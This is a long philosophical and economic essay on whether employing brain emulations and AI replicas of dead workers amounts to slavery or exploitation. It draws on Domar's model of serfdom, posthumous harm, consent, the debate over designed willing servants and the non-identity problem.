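In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar asks when forced labor is profitable. He begins with Russia, where peasants were free in 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. Moscow was fighting long wars and supported its soldiers by giving them estates. The estates brought in little because land was plentiful and peasants could leave for better soil along the Volga. Landowners competed for peasants until the government took away the peasants' right to move.

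Suppose a peasant family can grow ten sacks of grain on free land. A landowner who wants to hire them has to offer about ten sacks and so keeps nothing. If the family can survive on five sacks and the law forbids them to leave, the landowner can take the other five. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, although any two of them can.

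He also gave a rule for when a profit-seeking owner will free a slave:

Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws

Pf and Ps are what a free worker and a slave produce. Wf is the free worker's wage, and Ws is the cost of keeping the slave, including supervision. The owner frees the slave only if the extra output, Pf − Ps, is worth more than the extra pay, Wf − Ws. When a country becomes so crowded that wages fall to subsistence, the extra pay shrinks to almost nothing. Owners then have no reason to keep slaves, who go free "provided they stay poor", and the income goes to whoever owns the land.

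The hypothesis has not held up well as history. The Black Death made labor scarce in England, yet serfdom didn't come back. In his 1969 working paper *The Causes of Slavery*, Domar admitted that his hypothesis did little to explain this and suggested that landowners had been too divided to get a strict law. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) describes the rival view that scarcity weakened serfdom by giving peasants other places to go, such as vacant farms and town workshops. Advantage (2018), a University of Warwick magazine, says scholars largely dismissed Domar's idea after a long debate. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*, Conning later built a formal model of it in which the outcome also depends on production technology and on who initially owned the land.

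A shortage of workers seems to make holding them more profitable and escape easier. An emulation's employer might get the profit without the risk of escape, because the surgeon can't flee to a vacant farm. She would need somebody to rent her a computer.

### Two cents or a dollar

A commenter on *The Future of Slavery* applied Domar's model to emulations and concluded that low wages would be their best protection. The table uses running costs of $2.00 an hour and assumes that a free worker's output is worth exactly its wage. The first two wages come from the earlier examples of copies earning 1 percent and 50 percent above subsistence. The third is what a copy might earn before copying pushes pay down.

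| Free wage per hour | Most an owner can gain per hour | Output an owned copy can lose before freeing it pays |
|---|---|---|
| $2.02 | $0.02 | 1% |
| $3.00 | $1.00 | 33% |
| $50.00 | $48.00 | 96% |

At $2.02, an owner who spends even 1 percent of the running costs on monitoring loses the entire gain. Resentment that lowers output by more than 1 percent would also make ownership a bad deal, as would customers willing to pay slightly more for work done by free workers. Hanson also concludes in his book summary that low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves.

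If copies can hold out for $3.00, an owned copy could do almost a third less work than a free one and still be more profitable. Successful organizing therefore gives employers a reason to want to own copies, and copies who win higher pay have a greater need for a law against owning them.

The commenter also described a way to avoid the monitoring cost. An employer could punish one emulation harshly until it was afraid, copy it, and never have to punish the copies. Suppose this costs $10 million and the employer makes a million copies that each work 20,000 hours. The cost is then a twentieth of a cent per hour, which leaves nearly all of the two-cent gain, or almost $400 million over 20 billion hours. Low wages therefore protect copies only if an owner has to keep paying to control them every hour.

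Selecting a docile template is another way to lower the cost of control, but it also reduces the reason to own the worker. A template who will do whatever an employer asks would presumably accept $2.00 an hour as a free worker, which leaves an owner nothing to take. *Superintelligence 18* summarizes a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* headed "Voluntary slavery, casual death" as saying that digital minds might live much like slaves without literally being slaves, and that employers might select them for liking it. Whether liking it amounts to consent is a separate problem. One commenter on *Superintelligence 18* thought it fanciful to look for people willing to donate everything to an employer, since workers near subsistence have very little to donate.

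The same discussion turned to whether freedom is worth much at that wage. A commenter argued that most people in history were poor and that their lives were nothing like a slave's. Another asked what the difference was if the poor also had to do work they hated to survive. For an emulation, the answer depends on Hanson's other two rights. A free copy on $2.02 has hardly more income than an owned one, but its employer can't hurt it, and it can choose to stop. Its only alternative to the job may be getting switched off, which is a poor option, but a slave under full control wouldn't have it.

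### If reconstructions are property by default

Domar's landowners needed a government to stop peasants from leaving, but companies might end up owning emulations if the government does nothing. If the law treats a reconstruction as property, as it treats ordinary software, the company that made the surgeon owns her from the moment she wakes up, and freeing her requires a change in the law.

A default like this could keep slavery going after it stops being profitable. An owner who would not bother to enslave a worker for two cents an hour may not bother to free one either. Domar noted that owners in a crowded society might keep slaves for prestige, or because they found slaves more reliable than hired workers.

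Owners would also have the most to lose from a ban at the beginning, when legislators are writing the first rules. Emulations would still be rare then, and a copy could earn something like $50 an hour, of which a ban would cost its owner $48. Hanson finds it somewhat reassuring that slaves were usually a minority in the past, and gives a figure of about 10 percent for the American South. Hansen corrects this figure, putting the share at between at least 25 percent in Tennessee and 57 percent in South Carolina. He adds that the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped people buy slaves. Hanson counts better credit markets among the forces that discourage slavery today, so the South is evidence against that claim as well.

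Copying would also change what an owner owns. Domar notes that the price of a slave roughly equals what the slave will earn for the owner over a lifetime, and that breeders profited because people can't multiply quickly. Emulations could be copied quickly, so competing sellers would push the price of another copy of the surgeon close to zero. The valuable property would be the template and the exclusive right to copy it.

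In ancient Rome, an owner could give a slave some independence while the law still treated the slave as property. The owner could let the slave manage a fund called a *peculium*, an arrangement that resembles Hanson's mixed control. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) follows the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo in comparing the *peculium* to an early limited liability company. Some writers on AI have used it as a precedent for giving AI systems legal personality, but *From Slaves to Synths?* considers long-discarded slave law a poor basis for that. An emulation's owner could offer her a similar fund because it made her work harder, and take it back when it didn't.

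*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that classifying these systems as objects could affect the absolute prohibition of slavery in international law. It also argues that slavery confused the legal systems of Rome and early America, which had to deal with people whose status was vague or contradictory. An emulated surgeon would be a similarly hard case, because the hospital would trust her judgment in the operating room but list her as equipment.

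Hanson expects that when employers need more control than an ordinary job gives them, "debt should be good enough". But a debtor has to be able to sign a contract, earn money and keep what is left after the payments. If the law treats the surgeon as an object, she can't do any of these things, so she can't owe the hospital for her scan, buy herself out, or keep the $17.50 that would let her refuse a job for a year.

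## Whose consent is needed

A hospital that emulates its best surgeon may have a form she signed before she died, agreeing to work after death. She signed it without ever having been an emulation. The emulation may remember signing the form but has not signed anything herself. The hospital therefore has two possible people to ask for consent: the person who died and the reconstructed mind, if there is one.

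A hospital that reconstructs a dead surgeon as a digital worker could wrong either the surgeon or the reconstruction without wronging the other. Suppose the surgeon refused in writing and the hospital built a replica of her anyway from recordings of her teaching. The hospital has ignored her wishes, but it hasn't wronged the replica, which has no experiences. Now suppose she agreed, and her emulation finds the work unbearable. The hospital has kept to her terms but wronged the emulation. Every reconstructed worker today is a replica, so for now the only consent at issue is that of the person who died.

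### Whether anyone can wrong the dead

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that ignoring a dead woman's wishes can harm her, even though she will never find out. On his account, to harm someone is to set back one of her interests, and people have interests in things they never experience. A slander, for example, damages a woman's interest in her reputation even if she never hears of it. Her interests in her reputation, her children and her unfinished projects can outlast her, so events after her death can set them back too.

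It is harder to say who suffers the harm, and when. George Pitcher argued in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) that the victim is the person as she was when she was alive, and Feinberg accepted this answer. It does not require later events to cause earlier ones. If the world ended under the president who followed Ronald Reagan, Pitcher wrote, it would already have been true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president. Likewise, if a structural engineer wrote in 2020 that nobody should ever imitate her, and a company builds a replica of her in 2040, after her death, the company makes it true that in 2020 she cared about something that was going to fail.

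Ernest Partridge had argued the opposite in *Posthumous Interests and Posthumous Respect* (1981), on the grounds that an interest needs someone for whom things can go well or badly, and no such person exists after death. Pitcher avoids this objection by treating the person who was alive as the one harmed. But the engineer's life in 2020 contains the same events and feelings whether or not the company builds the replica, so it is odd to say she was worse off if it does. James Stacey Taylor's *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (2012) also rejects posthumous harm.

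Partridge still thought that people should keep their promises to the dead. Everyone alive benefits from being able to rely on wills and promises, which would be impossible if people broke them as soon as someone died. An employer therefore has a reason to respect a worker's refusal even if death ends all interests. Workers who expect companies to ignore their refusals may also delete their records or spoil them with tools like anti-distill.skill.

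If Feinberg and Pitcher are right, how badly a company wrongs the engineer depends partly on what job the replica does. A replica that gives bad structural advice under her name damages her reputation. If she was a pacifist, a replica that helps design missiles goes against her convictions. A replica that fills in spreadsheets anonymously barely harms any interest she had, except her wish not to be copied.

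### Express, presumed and hypothetical consent

*Express consent* is consent that the person actually gave. It is the best kind, but it covers only what the person had in mind. A surgeon might agree to a replica that trains junior doctors without imagining that the hospital would sell it to an insurer to contest patients' claims. *Digital Doppelgangers* (2025) warns that people who willingly make an AI replica of themselves may not fully understand the long-term implications. It also asks whether a company can keep using versions derived from a replica after the person decides to delete it. For a worker that anyone can copy, a useful agreement would have to specify how many copies can be made, how long they can run, who gets the money, and whether the owner may edit them.

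Employment contracts are likely to contain much vaguer consent. Andrew Bratt, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG, says it is legally unsettled whether former employees could object that continued use of their digital twins exploits their professional persona. He advises employers to address this in the employment agreement. But signing a forty-page contract on the first morning of a job is hardly a decision to work after death. A 2024 California law, AB 2602, makes some of these clauses unenforceable when a digital replica would do work that the person would otherwise have done in person, the contract doesn't describe the uses reasonably specifically, and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union.

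*Presumed consent* treats silence as a yes, as some countries do for organ donation. Masaki Iwasaki, a legal scholar at Seoul National University, favors the opposite default, as De Gruyter's *Resurrection Consent* (2024) reports. His reasoning uses a simple model in which b is what a person would gain or lose from their own resurrection and e is the cost of putting a decision in writing:

- If the law requires a yes, only people with b > e bother to give one.
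- If the law presumes a yes, only people with b < −e bother to refuse.
- Everyone in between does nothing and gets the default.

Suppose that either refusing or giving consent takes $100 worth of trouble. Under presumed consent, someone who would lose $60 by being resurrected won't bother to refuse, so a company can go ahead. If the law requires explicit consent, someone who would gain $60 won't bother to give it and misses out. Requiring explicit consent therefore tends to do better when most people dislike the idea of being resurrected. The case for requiring it is probably stronger for work than for mourning, because an employer profits when people don't refuse and so has a reason to make refusing difficult.

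*Hypothetical consent* is the consent a person would have given if asked. It is a weak substitute for actual consent, since a neighbor who would have lent you her car still has a complaint if you take it without asking. Doctors rely on it to treat unconscious patients, but they are trying to help the patient, while an employer wants the labor for its own benefit.

Relatives might know what the person would have wanted, but they may also want the money a copy could earn. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), which is about digital duplicates in Holocaust testimony, asks what should happen if next of kin use a duplicate to promote a political cause that the dead person opposed. A company could ask a replica whether its original would have agreed, but the answer may be unreliable because digital twins have so far predicted little of how one person's answers differ from another's.

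### What the surveys asked

In August 2023 Iwasaki gave 222 American adults a story about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her friends consider paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android" from the texts, audio and images she left. Participants rated how socially acceptable this would be without knowing Catherine's wishes, then rated it again after being randomly assigned to learn either that she had agreed or that she had disagreed.

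| What participants knew | Acceptable | Neutral | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her wishes were unknown | 11% | 12% | 77% |
| Her parents agreed | 27% | 16% | 57% |
| She had agreed | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| She had disagreed | 3% | 8% | 89% |

When asked to imagine themselves in Catherine's place, 59 percent of respondents said they would have disagreed with their friends' plan, and 28 percent said they would have agreed. The study is small and uses one sympathetic story, but the gap between 58 and 3 percent is too large to attribute to chance. Parental consent helped much less than Catherine's own consent.

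Whatever Inc, a company that had recreated a Japanese comedian's dead mother for television, ran a study called Digital Employment After Death. According to its own account, Immerse's *Guidelines for ethical virtual resurrection of the "working dead"*, it surveyed 1,000 people in the US and Japan. Two-thirds would not want to be digitally resurrected using their personal data and AI, and three-quarters would not want to resurrect others. The account doesn't include the survey's date or exact wording, or specify whether the 1,000 is a total or a figure for each country. Both results are about resurrection in general rather than work. The finding most relevant to work is that people resisted being forced to do or say things they hadn't done or said in life. The company also offers a declaration form modeled on organ donation, so that people can opt in.

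*Social Survey about Publicly Opened Usages of Deceased Person's Personal Data*, by Nakagawa and Orita, examines how businesses use the data of the dead. In a related survey in Japan, 2,749 people said which public uses of their own data they would accept after death. About 4 to 5 percent would let an AI system based on their posts answer other users' questions. More people accepted this if the company paid them while they were alive than if it paid their heirs or nobody. Fourteen percent said they would use another person's data for profit after that person's death if they had inherited it or the person's wishes were unclear.

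Other recent results come mostly from companies and vary with the question. In a 2024 survey by the security firm Kaspersky, reported in PYMNTS's *Forever Online*, 38 percent called it unacceptable to create a digital identity of a dead person and 35 percent called it acceptable. A survey by Willful, which sells online wills, found that 76 percent of Ontarians would not want their partner turned into a chatbot, according to Now Toronto's *Would you talk to an AI version of a loved one*. In an EduBrain survey of 3,000 people across three generations, a third of millennials and a quarter of Generation Z wanted to preserve themselves using AI, compared with a tenth of Generation X, according to TechRadar. *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality* (2025) found negative, neutral and positive reactions among young people in China.

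These numbers support asking people before resurrecting them, but they are weak evidence of whether people would agree to be employed. Someone who wants her grandchildren to be able to talk to her hasn't agreed to process insurance claims. A survey about labor would have to specify the employer, the job, who gets the wages, and whether the worker might have experiences.

### Whether a signature binds the reconstruction

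The hospital can argue that the emulated surgeon is bound by her form because she remembers signing it, has the same values as the woman who signed it, and wouldn't exist without it. It could add that people are still bound by their contracts after they go to sleep and wake up.

A consent form that a surgeon signed before she died doesn't let a hospital force her emulation to work, whether or not the emulation is the same person as the surgeon. If she is the same person, she can change her mind as any worker can. American and English courts may make a surgeon who breaks her contract pay damages, but they don't order her to operate. If she is a different person, she never signed the form, and one adult can't sign away another's labor. This second view seems more natural once the hospital runs a thousand copies, since a thousand separate people can't all be one woman. At most, the emulation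 might owe money for her scan, and only if she is the person who asked for it.

*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* raises the possibility that nobody can truly consent to a digital duplicate, just as nobody can truly consent to slavery. That seems too strong for a replica, which has no life of its own to give up. For a conscious reconstruction, the comparison fits any agreement that rules out quitting. The dead surgeon's consent form makes better sense as permission to create the emulation, which is then free to decide whether to work.

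### Whether a designed yes counts

The hospital might get around this by ensuring that the emulation wants the job. It could choose a docile template, as Caplan expects owners to do, or edit the emulation until she agrees. Philosophers have mostly debated a simpler case, in which someone designs a mind from scratch to enjoy serving.

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defended designing robots that want to serve human ends. He developed the case in *Designing People to Serve*, which imagines a machine that makes artificial people to order:

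1. Using the machine to make an ordinary person would be no worse than having a child.
2. Making a person who loves mathematics would be no worse either, since some people may be born with a strong taste for it.
3. Natural selection might one day produce people who love nothing more than helping others. Giving birth to one wouldn't be wrong, so making an exact duplicate with the machine shouldn't be.
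4. If a love of laundry is no stronger than a love of sculpting, the person who has it is equally free.

Petersen adds that people who do laundry because they love it are pursuing their own ends, so we don't use them merely as a means to ours. If one of them reasoned her way out of loving laundry, forcing her to continue would be wrong. If she still loved it and the laundry ran out, we would have to find her more. He admits that he sometimes still feels that something here is "ethically fishy", but he doesn't trust the feeling without a better argument for it.

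Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that making willing servants impairs the servants' autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves. He argues that this holds even in a case about as favorable to Petersen as possible, where the servants enjoy their work, can leave whenever they like, never do anything immoral and never had other desires that someone overwrote. Such a servant wants to vacuum only because a human wants a clean room, so all its desires derive from someone else's. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. The servant is worse off in this respect, because even the most deferential wife has some desires of her own. The servant's makers also gave it its desires for their own benefit, which Bales considers a failure to respect it as an agent.

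Petersen points out that people bred Labradors to enjoy fetching, apparently without wronging them. Bales replies that Labradors have many desires independent of what humans want, and often want to keep fetching after their owners want to stop.

The main disagreement is whether two people with identical minds can differ in autonomy because of how they got those minds. Petersen's duplicate argument assumes they can't, while Bales assumes they can and borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hardworking graduate student, and Beth is happy but less industrious, so the dean hypnotizes Beth into becoming Ann's psychological twin. Only Beth seems to have lost her autonomy. The example convincingly shows what is wrong with changing somebody, but it is weaker evidence about designed servants, who had no earlier selves to overwrite.

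Others share all or part of Bales's conclusion. *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) argues that it is unethical to program agents with human-level intelligence to be obedient servants. According to Bales, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2020) focus on servants who would give up their existence for something trivial, which shows a lack of self-respect. They also want designers to leave such minds open to developing other values.

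An edited reconstruction is much harder to defend than a mind designed from scratch. Petersen distinguishes his proposal from "brainwashing a person with contrary desires already in place", and Bales sets brainwashing aside as a different problem. If the hospital runs the surgeon's emulation, hears her refuse, and edits her until she agrees, it has done to her what the dean did to Beth. The hospital could edit the scan before running it so that no emulation ever had the contrary desires, but the surgeon still had them when she was alive.

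Petersen's other defense also fails for the emulated surgeon. He argues that a laundry lover has no complaint about her design, because with a different design she wouldn't have existed. Bales answers with Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child's life is worth living. The surgeon's complaint doesn't depend on this example, because the hospital could have run the same scan unedited. If the edit was small, she would have existed anyway and kept her own desires.

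An unedited surgeon who likes operating is in the best position to give real consent. She has children, opinions and a desire to retire early, and her wish to operate comes from her own career, so Bales's objection barely applies to her. An employer who wants real consent should therefore edit her as little as possible and accept that she may refuse.

Choosing an agreeable person to copy is less troubling than editing someone to be agreeable, because she was agreeable before anyone chose her. Choosing among altered copies is worse. Suppose the hospital wakes 1,000 copies of the surgeon, each with small random changes, keeps the five that accept its terms, and ends the lives of the 995 that refuse by deleting them. The five may be sincere, but with enough copies the hospital could find a few that would accept almost any terms, so their agreement is poor evidence that the surgeon would have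 found the terms acceptable.

### Four people

A bookkeeper signs an agreement that lets her firm run a replica of her for ten years after her death, in return for payments to her daughter. If the firm keeps to the terms, it wrongs nobody whose consent it needed. Running the replica for an eleventh year would require new permission, which she can no longer give. If the agreement also covers emulation, the firm may scan her brain, but the emulated bookkeeper must be free to resign when she wakes up.

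Suppose a novelist's will forbids any reconstruction, but her publisher builds a replica to write sequels. This harms her on Feinberg and Pitcher's view, and on Partridge's it breaks a trust that living authors rely on. On either view, the publisher should not have built the replica, whether or not anyone could enforce the will. If the publisher instead emulates her and the emulation is delighted to be alive, that is a good reason not to switch her off, but it doesn't show that the publisher had any right to make her. The emulation could forgive the publisher if she is the same person as the novelist, but forgiveness presupposes that the publisher did wrong.

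Nobody preserved the brain of a railway engineer who died in 1850, so any reconstruction of him would be a replica based on his letters. He could neither agree nor refuse. Requiring explicit consent would exclude everyone of his time, and presuming consent unless a person had objected would include them all, since none of them had a chance to object. Guessing what he would have said isn't much help either, because he would have needed computers explained to him before he could answer. His letters could still rule out some jobs. If he campaigned against slavery, a company shouldn't use his replica to defend it. Using the replica as a museum guide that answers questions about his bridges and makes clear which answers are guesses would be roughly what historians already do with his letters.

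The surgeon signed the hospital's form because she wanted the wages to pay for her grandchildren's education, but her emulation wakes up and refuses to work. Letting the emulation stop would frustrate the surgeon's wish. But if the two are different people, she wished for somebody else to spend her life working, and if they are the same person, she has changed her mind. The emulation's refusal should therefore prevail. A replica might also object, perhaps because the surgeon's emails were full of complaints about long shifts. The hospital could ignore that objection without wronging the replica, but it would have to be confident that it had built only a replica.

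## Whether the reconstructed worker is exploited

An emulated surgeon could freely agree to work for a hospital and still get a terrible deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) opens by defining exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer pointed out that a deal can be exploitative even when both sides gain from it. Suppose a hiker is lost in the desert and a stranger sells her a bottle of water for $1,000. She gains from the sale because she would rather pay than die, but the stranger still exploits her because she ends up worse off than she would have been at a fair price.

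Wertheimer's fair price is what the water would cost in a competitive market where neither side could take special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. That might be $2. On this account, an employer can't answer a charge of exploitation just by showing that the worker is better off with the job than without it.

### An unconscious replica

A replica has no interests, so a company can't treat it unfairly or exploit it. If a hospital's replica of the surgeon answers trainees' questions all night without pay, the hospital could still be exploiting the dead surgeon, her heirs, her former colleagues or the trainees.

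The surgeon worked when she recorded her lectures and wrote her case notes, but she does no work when the replica answers a question. Her recordings and notes are dead labor in Marx's sense. *The Political Economy of Death in the Age of Information*, by Öhman and Floridi, describes digital remains as dead labor that makes money only when living people do something with it. A dead user's Facebook profile, for example, earns nothing unless friends keep visiting it and seeing the advertisements.

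In Marx's theory, employers exploit workers by paying them less than the value of what they produce. The replica wouldn't make the surgeon a worker again, so a Marxist who thought the hospital had exploited her would have to show that it underpaid her while she was alive. The replica might make that underpayment look larger, because it shows that her old notes are worth money she was never paid.

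Some recent writers use "labor" more loosely. In Divon and Pentzold's account of "spectral labor," the dead are raw material, so they could drop the word and still accuse companies of exploiting the dead. But they would need to show that the dead have interests a company can set back, as Feinberg and Pitcher believed, and that the company's gain is unfair as well as unauthorized.

Tamara Kneese, who studies what happens to people's data after death, writes in the University of Helsinki's *Mining the dead* that social data has allowed the dead "to remain productive". Most of her argument is about the living. She says that mourners made dead users valuable to platforms, that later generations have to maintain the memorials, and that unions are fighting the use of AI to replace living workers with dead ones. Data & Society's *Caring for Digital Remains* similarly describes her book *Death Glitch*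 as arguing that death reveals the collective labor behind digital production. She could support a charge of exploitation without showing that the dead do anything, but she would need evidence about who does this upkeep, who profits from it and who loses work.

*Commodifying death*, a 2025 article, makes the boldest claim, that AI systems simulating the dead are "a new kind of post-life laborer", producing value through emotional labor, social maintenance and new content. Its main example is Bina48, a robot modeled on a black woman, which the article connects to histories of racial and gendered exploitation. To justify the word "laborer", the article would have to show that the software performs labor in a sense that a printer doesn't. That is difficult for emotional labor, which usually means managing your own feelings as part of a job. The point about race and gender is stronger because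 it concerns whose identity a company turns into a product, and it holds even if the robot isn't a laborer.

Öhman and Floridi think nobody can exploit the dead by denying them a share of the profit. They object instead that companies violate the dignity of the dead by reshaping their remains to sell better. Eter9, for example, was a social network whose AI agents stood in for users who were offline or dead and sought out contact with other people. An antisocial user would leave behind an agent more sociable than they had been.

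A dead surgeon can't spend money, but she may have wanted her daughter to have it. Suppose she always charged for teaching and meant the fees to go to her daughter. A hospital now uses her reconstruction to teach and pays the daughter nothing, because the surgeon can no longer bargain. If Pitcher is right that events after a person's death can harm the person who was alive, the hospital has taken unfair advantage of the surgeon, even though she isn't doing the work.

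### A conscious worker who is glad to exist

Now suppose, hypothetically, that the hospital runs a conscious copy of the surgeon and pays her $2 an hour, which just covers her computer. She finds the work tiring but is glad to be alive. The hospital could defend itself like this:

1. If the hospital hadn't wanted cheap labor, it wouldn't have run this copy, and she wouldn't exist.
2. Her life is worth living, and she prefers it to never having existed.
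3. The hospital has therefore not made her worse off.
4. You can't wrong someone without making them worse off.
5. The hospital therefore hasn't wronged her, so it hasn't exploited her.

The opening premise supports the defense only if her existence depends on her low pay. But running her and paying her $2 are separate decisions, and once she is running, the hospital could pay her $3 without changing who she is. Similarly, a father who underfeeds his daughter can't excuse himself by saying that she owes him her existence.

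*The Ethics of Procreation* (Kazez 2010) retells Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child only to sell him into slavery. The couple want $50,000 for a yacht and know that they can't back out once they have signed the contract, so after signing they can't have this child and treat him better. The master turns out to be reasonably enlightened, and the child grows up with a life worth living and doesn't wish he had never been born. A hospital would be in a similar position if it could borrow the money for another computer only by fixing the copy's wages before she existed.

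The second premise also proves little, because the child can be glad that he exists and still object to being a slave. Likewise, the surgeon can prefer her life to not existing and still think $2 an hour is a disgrace. Her gladness is even weaker evidence if the hospital chose or edited her to be content.

### The non-identity problem

Kavka's case is one version of the *non-identity problem*, which he, Derek Parfit and James Woodward made well known in the early 1980s. Suppose a woman conceives a child now, although she could look after a child much better in two years. If she waited, she would have a different child, from a different egg and sperm, so the child she has now can't complain that waiting would have been better for him.

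According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, the difficulty comes from combining this fact with the idea, in Parfit's words, that "what is bad must be bad for someone". If the child's life is worth living and nobody else suffers, his mother seems to have done nothing bad. Yet many people think some choices like hers are wrong.

The problem is less severe for emulations in one respect. Parents who wait two years to conceive will have a different child, but a hospital can store a scan for two years and then run the same file on better terms.

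The non-identity problem returns when the wage affects the number of copies. Suppose a hospital chain would run 1,000 copies of a surgeon at $2 an hour but only 600 at $3. If it pays $2, 400 copies exist only because the pay is low, while the other 600 would have existed anyway and earned more. If nothing distinguishes the copies beforehand, each could say that she had a 60 percent chance of existing at the higher wage.

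Whether that gamble would have been good for her depends on how much the extra dollar improves her life. Suppose a life at $2 is worth 1 unit and never existing is worth 0, although philosophers disagree about whether such a comparison makes sense. If a life at $3 is worth 2 units, the higher wage gives her an expected 1.2 units and she should prefer it. If it is worth only 1.5 units, she gets an expected 0.9 and does better under the lower wage. The hospital therefore can't assume that its low wage benefited every copy.

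### Fairness, rights and a creator's duties

Most critics would attack the fourth step, that you can't wrong someone without making them worse off. If Wertheimer is right, the hiker is a counterexample, because the water seller wronged her by overcharging even though the sale left her better off.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which an hour of a worker's labor is worth $10 to an employer, the worker needs $2 to live, and the employer pays $3. Together they create a surplus of $8, and the employer keeps $7. If the surgeon's hour sells for $10 and she gets only her subsistence wage, which is also $2, the hospital keeps all $8.

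In Hanson's scenario, however, copying continues until an hour of surgery sells for about $2, so the employer makes almost nothing from her. Her wage looks like a competitive market price, so it may not be exploitative on Wertheimer's account. He allowed that such a price could still be unjust. But it would be odd if employers could stop exploiting copies by making enough of them to drive down their pay.

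The market's history may explain the oddness. The philosopher Hillel Steiner thinks a low wage is exploitative only if it results from an earlier injustice, and an abundance of willing workers isn't an injustice in itself. But here employers created the abundance by copying the worker. If the surgeon had a right to veto copies and the hospital ignored it, her low wage results from that wrong, even in a perfectly competitive market. If she had no such right, her $2 wage isn't exploitative on Steiner's view.

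The charge of exploitation may fit the owners of the computers better than the employer, since they receive her whole wage as rent. The nineteenth-century writer Thomas Hodgskin thought that capitalists and landlords both exploit people by collecting income from what they own. The economist John Roemer later proposed testing for exploitation by asking whether workers would be better off, and owners worse off, if the workers left with an equal share of society's productive property. Copies would probably count as exploited under this test, because leaving with an equal share of the data centers would let them keep some of the rent they now pay. If the rent only covers the real cost of chips and power, though, they may gain very little.

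Nicholas Vrousalis, another philosopher, thinks exploitation means enriching yourself by using your power over someone, even if the price is fair. Richard Arneson objects that a shopkeeper who sells a hungry person a sandwich at the normal price also uses their need, and does nothing wrong. That objection works for sandwiches, but less well for a hospital that can switch the surgeon off if she refuses a shift. The hospital has much more power over her than a shopkeeper has over a customer, and it would still have that power if it paid her $50.

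The hospital's strongest reply relies on the *non-worseness claim*. If you have a right not to deal with someone, then a deal that they agree to, that benefits them and that hurts nobody else can't be worse than no deal. Most people who write about exploitation doubt the claim. Someone who accepts it can still condemn people who overcharge disaster victims, if they conclude that people who offer no help are just as bad. That conclusion is much less plausible in the surgeon's case, because a hospital that never runs another copy hasn't neglected anybody. So her defenders have to reject the claim and say that benefiting her unfairly can be worse than not creating her.

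This is less strange than it sounds, because people don't have to have children but owe them a great deal if they do. The reply from rights is similar. A child has a right not to be a slave, so the couple wrong him even if he is glad to be alive. By the same reasoning, it is wrong to own the surgeon or forbid her to quit. But the reply is less useful for judging her pay, because it isn't obvious that anyone has a right to more than $2 an hour.

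Other philosophers say these choices are wrong because of the creator's reasons. The couple had a child to get a yacht, and the hospital made a copy to get cheap labor. But many farmers had children partly for their labor and then brought them up well, so how a creator treats the child or copy afterwards seems to matter more than the original motive.

The hospital made the surgeon dependent on its computers, so it plausibly owes her some protection from that dependence, starting with a way to leave without dying. She needs only $17.50 a year to keep running very slowly, so the hospital could hardly claim that it can't afford this.

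### If the worker is the same person revived

The defense assumes that the hospital created someone new. If the emulation is the same person as the surgeon who died, the hospital brought her back, and without its demand for labor she would still be dead. The non-identity problem then does not arise, because the same woman is better or worse off depending on the terms she gets.

This helps the hospital's case in one way, because it can now say that it saved a particular woman's life and gave her back to her grandchildren. But rescuers can exploit people too. If a man in a boat demands $100,000 to pull out a drowning woman, many would say he takes unfair advantage of her. John Locke thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100.

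A fair charge for revival would presumably be close to what revival costs. Suppose scanning the surgeon's brain cost $5 million and she earns $50 an hour, or $48 after paying for her hardware. She would need about 104,000 hours, or 52 years of full-time work, to repay the hospital. If the hospital runs 1,000 copies at that wage, they can repay it in about 104 hours each. The hospital therefore couldn't justify still taking most of their pay after a month as a charge for revival.

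The hospital also can't claim to have rescued 1,000 people. If emulation can bring the dead woman back at all, one running emulation is enough to do it. The hospital made the other 999 because it wanted more surgeons.

If we treat the emulation as a revived patient, she may also have claims that a new person wouldn't have. If she paid for her preservation and revival while she was alive, the hospital already owes her the revival and shouldn't charge her for it again. Even without a contract, one could argue that a hospital able to revive her cheaply has a duty to do so, as a lifeguard has a duty to save a swimmer. If so, it would be wrong for the hospital to demand years of labor in return.

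### A life not worth living

If the surgeon's copies work in constant pain and would rather never have existed, the defense fails at its second premise. The hospital has made something bad happen to them for its own profit, and we can see that this is wrong without solving the non-identity problem. It is wrong even if the template chose freely, because the copies are the ones who suffer.

Hanson gives the most extreme example in his 1994 essay, warning that pirates who stole one emulation could make millions of copies and torture them into working as slaves. The pirates might be hard to catch, because torturing an emulation needn't leave physical evidence.

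A legal employer could make the same kind of mistake without intending to. If Hanson's lawyer agrees to be copied but misjudges what the work feels like after a year without a body, her error affects every copy. The fact that the copies keep going is weak evidence that they are content, because people in miserable situations are often afraid to die. The hospital has wronged ten copies who are in agony even if the other 990 are glad to exist.

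### Many poor copies or a few rich ones

Hanson doubts that falling wages would be bad for people who copy themselves. He writes that copying would show they "prefer many poorer copies to a single richer copy", and compares them with parents who give up a life of leisure to pay for children.

The programmer Hal Finney (2000) disagreed in *Re: Upload Economics*, an email reply to Hanson. He thought every upload might prefer a world with 1,000 copies earning $1 million each to one with a million copies earning $1,000 each, but still agree to make one or two more copies. Since every new copy lowers everyone's wages, they could all end up in the low-wage world none of them wanted.

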